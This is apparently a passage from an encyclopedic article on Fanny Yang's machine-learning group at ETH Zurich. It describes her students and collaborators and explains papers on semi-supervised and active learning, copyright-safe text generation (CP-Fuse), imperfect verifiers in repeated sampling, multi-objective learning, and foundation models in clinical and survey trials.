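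A common framework would be useful because the properties that make a model trustworthy can interfere with one another. Adversarial training, for example, can make a model more robust but less accurate. Researchers often study robustness, privacy and fairness separately, each with its own definitions and methods, so they may guarantee one without knowing how much it harms the others.

### Doctoral students

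Alexandru Țifrea defended his doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Using Unlabeled Data*, under Yang in July 2024. That November he joined Google DeepMind to work on the post-training of language models. Two of his conference papers, written with Yang in 2023, examine how far unlabelled data can replace labels, which are harder to obtain because they often require an expert's time.

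One of them, with Gizem Yüce and Amartya Sanyal, is about semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If the data form two clusters, the unlabelled examples may be enough to find the boundary between them, and then only a few labels are needed to name the two sides. For example, if the boundary agrees with 90% of labels, a majority vote among five random labels names the sides correctly about 99% of the time. It is less clear whether an algorithm can also use the labels to improve the boundary itself, and so gain fully from both kinds of data. The paper studies this question by proving a lower bound, an amount of error that no algorithm can avoid.

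The other paper, *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, written with Jacob Clarysse and Yang, covers the failure of active learning that Yang described in her 2023 lecture. Margin-based sampling picks the examples closest to the current decision boundary, where the model is least certain, because a label for an easy example should add little. The paper identifies conditions under which choosing examples at random works better.

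A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the sign of one feature determines the label, and its size is spread evenly between 1 and 5. Another 1,000 features are pure noise with variance 1. The learner has 100 labelled examples. It reverses the sign of every feature in the negative examples, averages all 100, and uses the result as its weights. The weight on the useful feature is then $s$, the average size of that feature among the labelled examples. The noise does not cancel completely, and the weights on the other features have a combined length of about $\sqrt{1000/100}=\sqrt{10}$. On a new example whose useful feature has size $u$, the probability of a mistake is

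$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s\,u}{\sqrt{10}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as in the formula for directed attacks.

With random examples, $s$ is about 3 and the average error is about 2.4%. If the learner instead takes only the examples closest to the true boundary from a large pool, their useful feature has a size close to 1, so $s$ is also close to 1, but the noise is as large as before. The average error rises to about 19%. These examples are the hardest to classify because they contain the least signal, and with so few labels the learner can't separate that signal from the noise. With 10,000 labels, the noise weights shrink to a tenth of their length, and both errors fall below 0.1%. Directed attacks do similar damage in adversarial training.

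Yang supervised other students jointly with a second professor. Daniil Dmitriev was a doctoral fellow of the ETH AI Center, the university's interdisciplinary centre for AI research. In congratulating Dmitriev on graduating, the ETH AI Center (2025) named Yang and Afonso Bandeira as the supervisors. Dmitriev, Yang and six others wrote *Robust Mixture Learning When Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024), listed in ML Anthology's *Yang, Fanny*. The paper addresses how to find the centre of each group in a mixed population when some of the data are corrupt. If the smallest group makes up 3% of the data and outliers make up 5%, the outliers can form a false group that no algorithm can tell from the real one using the data alone. A realistic goal is a short list of candidate centres that includes all the true ones.

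Javier Abad Martínez, who publishes as Javier Abad, began a doctorate under Yang in December 2022 as a fellow of the ETH AI Center, with a planned end date of July 2026. According to a speaker biography on Underline, a platform for conference recordings, Abad's co-supervisors are Julia Vogt, who works on medical data at ETH, and Bjoern Menze, who works on quantitative biomedicine at the University of Zurich. Abad worked on causal inference, privacy and the safety of language models, and spent parts of 2025 at Apple and Google DeepMind.

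Abad's work on privacy includes a 2024 paper with Konstantin Donhauser, Neha Hulkund and Yang on releasing data about people without exposing individuals. Removing names is often not enough, because a rare combination of age, postcode and occupation can identify someone. An alternative is to publish artificial records whose overall statistics resemble those of the real data. The paper's method treats the artificial records as particles and moves them in small steps to improve the match. It draws on optimal transport, which measures the distance between two collections of points by the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

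Abad Martínez also belonged to the expert group for the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, which helps developers of large models comply with the EU's AI Act. That role does not indicate Yang's views on AI policy, and neither do her research topics or her 2023 lecture, which was about technical failures of training methods.

Piersilvio De Bartolomeis, another of Yang's doctoral students, works on making clinical trials more efficient by adding outside data and machine-learning models to their design and analysis. De Bartolomeis visited Issa Dahabreh's group at Harvard and later interned at Amazon in Seattle, using machine learning and experiments to select product offers. In *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025), De Bartolomeis, Julia Kostin, Abad, Yixin Wang and Yang combine data from several settings to estimate a treatment's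 effect. This is difficult outside a randomized trial because doctors choose who receives the treatment. If sicker patients are more likely to get a useful drug, a simple comparison can make it look harmful.

Linus Kühne started a doctorate in October 2025 as an ETH AI Center fellow, supervised by Yang and Jonas Peters of ETH's Seminar for Statistics. Kühne works on causality and generalization to new distributions, which appear together in the hospital example.

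### Postdocs and other collaborators

Junhyung Park joined the group as a postdoc from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where Krikamol Muandet and Bernhard Schölkopf had supervised Park's doctorate. Park works on statistical learning theory and on an axiomatic foundation for causality based on measure theory, the mathematics underlying modern probability. A theory of causality has to describe what to expect after bringing an event about, as well as what to expect after observing it, which ordinary probability already describes. Observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, for instance, but forcing the needle down does not. In autumn 2024 Park visited the Simons Institute in Berkeley for a programme on generalization, as did Abad.

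Nikola Konstantinov was a postdoctoral researcher with both Yang and the ETH computer scientist Martin Vechev, then joined the faculty of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia.

Several other researchers wrote repeatedly with Yang, though co-authorship does not by itself show that she supervised them. Donhauser's papers with her range from interpolation to privacy and causal inference. With Stefan Stojanovic, they wrote *Tight Bounds for Maximum $\ell_1$-Margin Classifiers* (2024), on a subject close to her doctorate. Among all linear classifiers whose weights have absolute values adding up to 1, the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier gives the highest possible score to its lowest-scoring training example. Boosting with small enough steps approaches this classifier if it runs indefinitely on data that a linear rule can separate. The paper bounds the error of this classifier, whereas Yang's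 early work on boosting concerned when to stop the algorithm.

Sanyal collaborated with Yang on semi-supervised learning, robust mixtures and privacy. *How to Make Semi-Private Learning Effective* (2023), which they wrote with Francesco Pinto and Yaxi Hu, is about training models on both public and private data. Privacy guarantees usually require adding random noise during training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person but also makes it less accurate. Public data don't need this protection, so a model can learn general patterns from them and rely less on the private data.

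## Recent work on copyright, verifiers, competing objectives and clinical trials

The group's privacy research is meant to keep trained models from revealing facts about individuals. Language models can also reproduce long passages of copyrighted books or code from their training data, which has led to multi-million-dollar lawsuits. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prevent such copying while the model generates text. The method first appeared that July in a workshop paper, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), and the full version was presented at ICLR in 2025.

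### Combining two models to prevent copying

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Abad and colleagues train two models on separate datasets that share no protected text. If one model memorizes a passage, that passage is very improbable under the other, and more so the longer it is. Their method, CP-Fuse, combines the models so that neither dominates the text.

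For each new token, CP-Fuse looks for the distribution $p$ that makes the larger of these two quantities as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i)-\log p_i(\text{text so far}),\qquad i=1,2.$$

The first term measures how far $p$ is from model $i$'s prediction. The second is larger for the model that assigns the existing text a lower probability, so that model gets more influence over the next token. The solution is always a product of powers of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, so the program only has to try a small grid of exponents.

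Suppose one model has memorized a passage and gives each next word a probability of 0.99, while a second model was not trained on it and gives each next word 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that there is only one alternative word at each step. A mixture with fixed, equal exponents continues the passage with probability 0.83 at every step, so it copies ten words in a row about one time in six. CP-Fuse continues it with probability 0.73 at the first word, 0.47 at the second, and 0.2 after that, the same as the second model, so its chance of copying ten words in a row is below one in a million.

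The researchers tested the method under difficult conditions by making the models memorize their data. They trained each model on 3,000 examples for 50 passes, then prompted it with the beginnings of those examples. The table gives the average length in characters of exact copies among the worst 5% of outputs for one of the two datasets.

| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
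|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Same models, told not to copy | 1,361 | 1,023 | 1,118 |
| Fixed, equal exponents | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| MemFree, a filter against exact copying | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model trained only on the other texts | 43 | 42 | 26 |

The last row shows how much overlap occurs by chance, and CP-Fuse comes close to it for stories. Abad and colleagues report an overall reduction of more than 25-fold, but for Python code it is about 21-fold. MemFree often avoided an exact match by adding a space or a spelling mistake. A plagiarism detector for code, which ignores such changes, gave MemFree's programs a score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse.

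The quality of the output hardly changed. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, compared with 42% and 43% for the two original models. On two other sets of programming tasks, it scored within a percentage point of them. Another language model rated its stories 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, about the same as the original models' stories. However, the original models were already overfitted after 50 passes over a small dataset, so it remains unclear how much quality a well-trained model would lose.

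The protection depends on how the texts are divided between the two datasets. If a famous poem appears in both, both models may memorize it, and CP-Fuse is not designed to avoid a passage to which both assign high probability. Keeping the datasets separate would be hard with text from the web, where people quote and repost the same works. Abad and colleagues left the effect of partial overlap to later research, along with tests on larger models and real protected books or songs.

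### Sampling answers with an imperfect verifier

Another way to improve a model's output is to have it answer a question several times and keep an answer that passes a check by a verifier. A verifier is a program or model that scores another model's answers, such as a program that runs tests on code or a second language model that judges an argument. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a verifier's mistakes limit the gain from repeated sampling. Florian Dorner was affiliated with ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where his co-authors Yatong Chen and André Cruz also worked. The paper was accepted for ICLR in April 2026, according to the institute's record.

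The true positive rate $T$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In rejection sampling, the model keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer. If the model is right with probability $\pi$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{T\pi}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{average number of samples}=\frac{1}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)}.$$

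If a model is right 30% of the time and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the verifier accepts 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones out of 100 samples. Accuracy among accepted answers rises to 24/38, or 63%, and each accepted answer takes about 2.6 samples. A stricter threshold might accept 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, or 12 right and 3.5 wrong out of 100. Accuracy is then 77%, but each accepted answer takes about 6.5 samples.

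Raising the threshold further helps only if the ratio $T/F$ keeps growing. In the example, the ratio rose from 4 to 8. If it stays at 8 for all stricter thresholds, accuracy stays at 77% however many samples the model draws. If instead only right answers receive the highest scores, and the strictest threshold accepts 10% of right answers and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100% at about 33 samples. These two verifiers could still give identical results in tests that go only up to 6.5 samples.

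Dorner and colleagues proved this in general using the ROC curve, which plots $T$ against $F$ for every threshold. Early gains depend on the part of the curve where the verifier accepts nearly everything, and the final accuracy depends on the part where it accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $s$, the final accuracy is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+1-\pi}.$$

Results with few samples therefore can't show how high accuracy will eventually go. Even with a well-behaved verifier, the same early results could be followed by no further improvement or by perfect accuracy.

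The more common method is best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. It has the same final accuracy as rejection sampling. But at the same average number of samples, rejection sampling is at least as accurate if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as $F$ grows. For the verifier whose ratio stays at 8, with straight lines joining the known points of its curve, an average of two samples gives 50% accuracy with rejection sampling and 43% with best-of-two. Best-of-two draws a second answer even when the first already has a high score, while rejection sampling stops there and can use the saved sample when it meets a run of bad answers. The practical advantages of best-of-n are that the number of samples is known in advance and a computer can draw all the answers at once.

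The researchers tested the theory on mathematics problems with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, using language models as verifiers. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a handful of questions, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close, but this mainly confirms the formulas, because the curves and the simulated results came from the same answers. The tests on two full sets of problems are more informative because accuracy and ROC curves vary between questions, which the theorems do not cover. Rejection sampling was again more accurate for the same average number of samples, and best-of-n caught up when it drew more. On one of the sets, accuracy was the same with a small and a large verifier at first and then diverged.

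The same ceiling may apply to training. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a model whenever the verifier accepts its answer and penalize it for moving too far from the original model. Dorner and colleagues proved that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best model under these rules gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. Such training would then make the model faster at producing answers the verifier accepts, but some of those answers would still be wrong.

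Others had already found limits of this kind in practice. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined a small Llama model that wrote programs and submitted them to tests. When wrong programs were penalized, at most three attempts were worthwhile, even with no penalty for computation, because further attempts increased the risk of accepting a faulty program. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), written at the same time as Dorner's paper, adds the generator's coverage to the analysis, because a verifier can only pick from what the generator produces.

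A newer paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), extends the analysis to a distribution of tasks and several generators. In its main setting, the system draws $N$ answers, submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and counts as failing if the verifier accepts none. Replacing the verifier with one that accepts equally many right answers but no wrong ones would raise the success rate by at most $N$ times the average false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this limit is one percentage point with ten samples, but 100 points with 1,000 samples, where it guarantees nothing. So a flawed verifier can look almost perfect in a small test. The paper also treats repeated checks of one answer as dependent, so running the verifier again may not remove its errors.

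### When one model has several objectives

A verifier's score measures quality as a single quantity, but developers often want a model to do well on several conflicting objectives. For example, a self-driving car should protect both its passengers and pedestrians. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) asked how much data a model needs to find good compromises, and whether unlabelled data can replace some of the labelled data.

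For each task, they measure the excess risk, which is the model's risk minus the lowest risk any model could achieve on that task. A model is Pareto optimal if no available alternative lowers one excess risk without raising another. To choose among such models, a developer can minimize either a weighted sum of the excess risks or the largest weighted excess risk. Using excess risk prevents a task with very noisy labels from dominating the choice just because every model does badly on it.

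A good compromise between tasks can require a more complicated model than any single task does. Suppose the right answer is always 0 in task 1 and always 1 in task 2, and the model can't tell which task an input comes from. Type A inputs make up 75% of task 1 and 25% of task 2, and the rest are type B. With squared error and equal weights, the best constant answer is 0.5, which has an excess risk of 0.25 on both tasks. If the model answers 0.25 for type A and 0.75 for type B, the excess risk on both falls to about 0.19. Finding this rule requires knowing how common each type is in each task, and unlabelled examples are enough for that.

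Here the unlabelled data show which task matters more for a given input, even if they contain no information about the right answer. Ordinary semi-supervised learning, by contrast, needs the input distribution to carry some information about the labels.

The algorithm has two steps:

1. Fit a simple model to the labelled data of each task separately.
2. Use these models to label the unlabelled inputs, then train a more complex model on these artificial labels to achieve the chosen compromise.

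It works for squared error because of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\,(Y-f(X))^2-\mathbb{E}\,(Y-f^*(X))^2=\mathbb{E}\,(f^*(X)-f(X))^2,$$

where $f^*$ is the best model for the task. The left side is the excess risk of $f$, and the right side contains no labels. Once the first step has estimated $f^*$ well, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the excess risk of any other model. Similar identities hold for the whole family of Bregman losses, which includes the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

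It does not hold for the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 40%, the best guesses are heads for the first and tails for the second. If one guess has to serve for both coins, heads is better, with an average error of 35% compared with 65% for tails. If the probabilities are 60% and 10%, the best separate guesses are the same, but tails is the better joint guess. A developer who knows the best answer to each task therefore still can't work out the best compromise from those answers alone. Wegel and colleagues proved that with this loss, a method that must work for every distribution can't reduce the order of the number of labelled examples needed, even with unlimited unlabelled data and the best classifier for each task. Their own algorithm can settle on the wrong compromise in cases where ordinary training on labelled data eventually finds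 the right one.

With Bregman losses, the new algorithm can need far fewer labelled examples. Let $d_H$ measure the complexity of the simple models and $d_G$ that of the models needed for a good compromise. Ordinary supervised learning needs on the order of $d_G/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples per task to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best compromise. The general theorem for the new algorithm replaces this with $d_H/\varepsilon^4$ labelled and $d_G/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples. With $d_H=10$, $d_G=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the number of labels falls from a million to 100,000. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, however, the new bound on labels is ten times the old one. A second theorem requires only $d_H/\varepsilon$ labels, which is 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, but it covers only weighted sums and places further conditions on the losses and the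 models.

The experiments used small artificial problems. In one problem with 4,096 unlabelled examples per task, the algorithm reached low error with few labels, while supervised training needed roughly 4,096 labels to match it. Adding unlabelled data for only one task eventually stopped helping, because the error on the other task remained.

### Model predictions in randomized trials

Wegel's algorithm assumes that the models supplying the artificial labels are nearly right. That assumption would be risky in a clinical trial, where a biased prediction could make a useless drug look effective. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) found a way to use model predictions in a trial and still reach valid conclusions when the predictions are wrong. Co-author Issa Dahabreh works on causal inference, epidemiology and biostatistics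 at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

The motivation is the difficulty of recruiting participants. The paper cites a sample of 2,579 recently closed trials, of which 481 (19%) failed because they could not recruit enough people. A foundation model (a model trained on very large amounts of general data) can predict how participants would respond at almost no cost, but its predictions are not guaranteed to be right.

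The method starts from a standard estimator known as AIPW. Suppose a coin toss assigns each participant to treatment ($A=1$) or control ($A=0$). A model uses the participant's characteristics $X$ to predict the outcome with treatment, $h(X,1)$, and without it, $h(X,0)$. If $Y$ is the observed outcome, the participant contributes

$$h(X,1)-h(X,0)+2A\,(Y-h(X,1))-2(1-A)\,(Y-h(X,0)),$$

and the average over all participants is the estimated effect. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the rest correct it using the model's errors on the actual outcomes.

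Suppose the true average outcome is 7 with treatment and 5 without, but the model predicts 10 and 5. The predicted effect is 5, while the true effect is 2. Treated participants score 3 points below their predictions on average, so the correction subtracts 3 and leaves 2. The correction cancels both constant errors and errors that vary from person to person, because the coin toss makes the treated group representative of everyone in the trial. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even when the predictions are bad, though it becomes noisier. Good predictions make it more precise by accounting for differences between participants that would otherwise look like chance.

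It is hard to know in advance which model predicts best, so De Bartolomeis and colleagues compute one estimate with each foundation model and another with a model fitted only to the trial's data. They then take the weighted average with the smallest estimated variance. For example, if two estimates have variances 4 and 5 and covariance 3, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 reduce the variance to about 3.7. The less precise estimate helps because its errors partly differ from those of the other. They proved that in large samples the combination is at least as precise as the best estimate in it, even if some of the models' predictions are useless.

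They tested the method mainly on survey experiments in sociology and foreign policy. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B each received a description of a participant, including age, income and political views. Each model then answered the survey question as that person would, with and without the treatment. The researchers averaged each model's answers over ten differently worded prompts. They then drew thousands of small samples from each completed study and used the full study's result as the true effect.

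The method needed up to 20% fewer participants to match the precision of the standard estimator with 75 people. In small samples it reduced the variance by 5% to 30%, depending on the study and the method of comparison. In larger samples the gain over standard AIPW was only 2% to 3%, because a model fitted to the trial's own data already predicted well. The confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as those from the standard methods, which matters because the theorem guarantees validity only for large samples.

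These results show how the method performs in surveys, where language models can draw on a great deal of writing about people's opinions. Its value in medicine is still unproven, since predicting how a patient will respond to a new drug is a different task. The theory also requires the foundation models to be independent of the trial data. If a model was trained on the published results of an old study, the method could perform better in a test on that study than it would in a new trial. But all three language models date from 2024, and more accurate predictions generally gave more precise estimates in the experiments, so newer models might do better.
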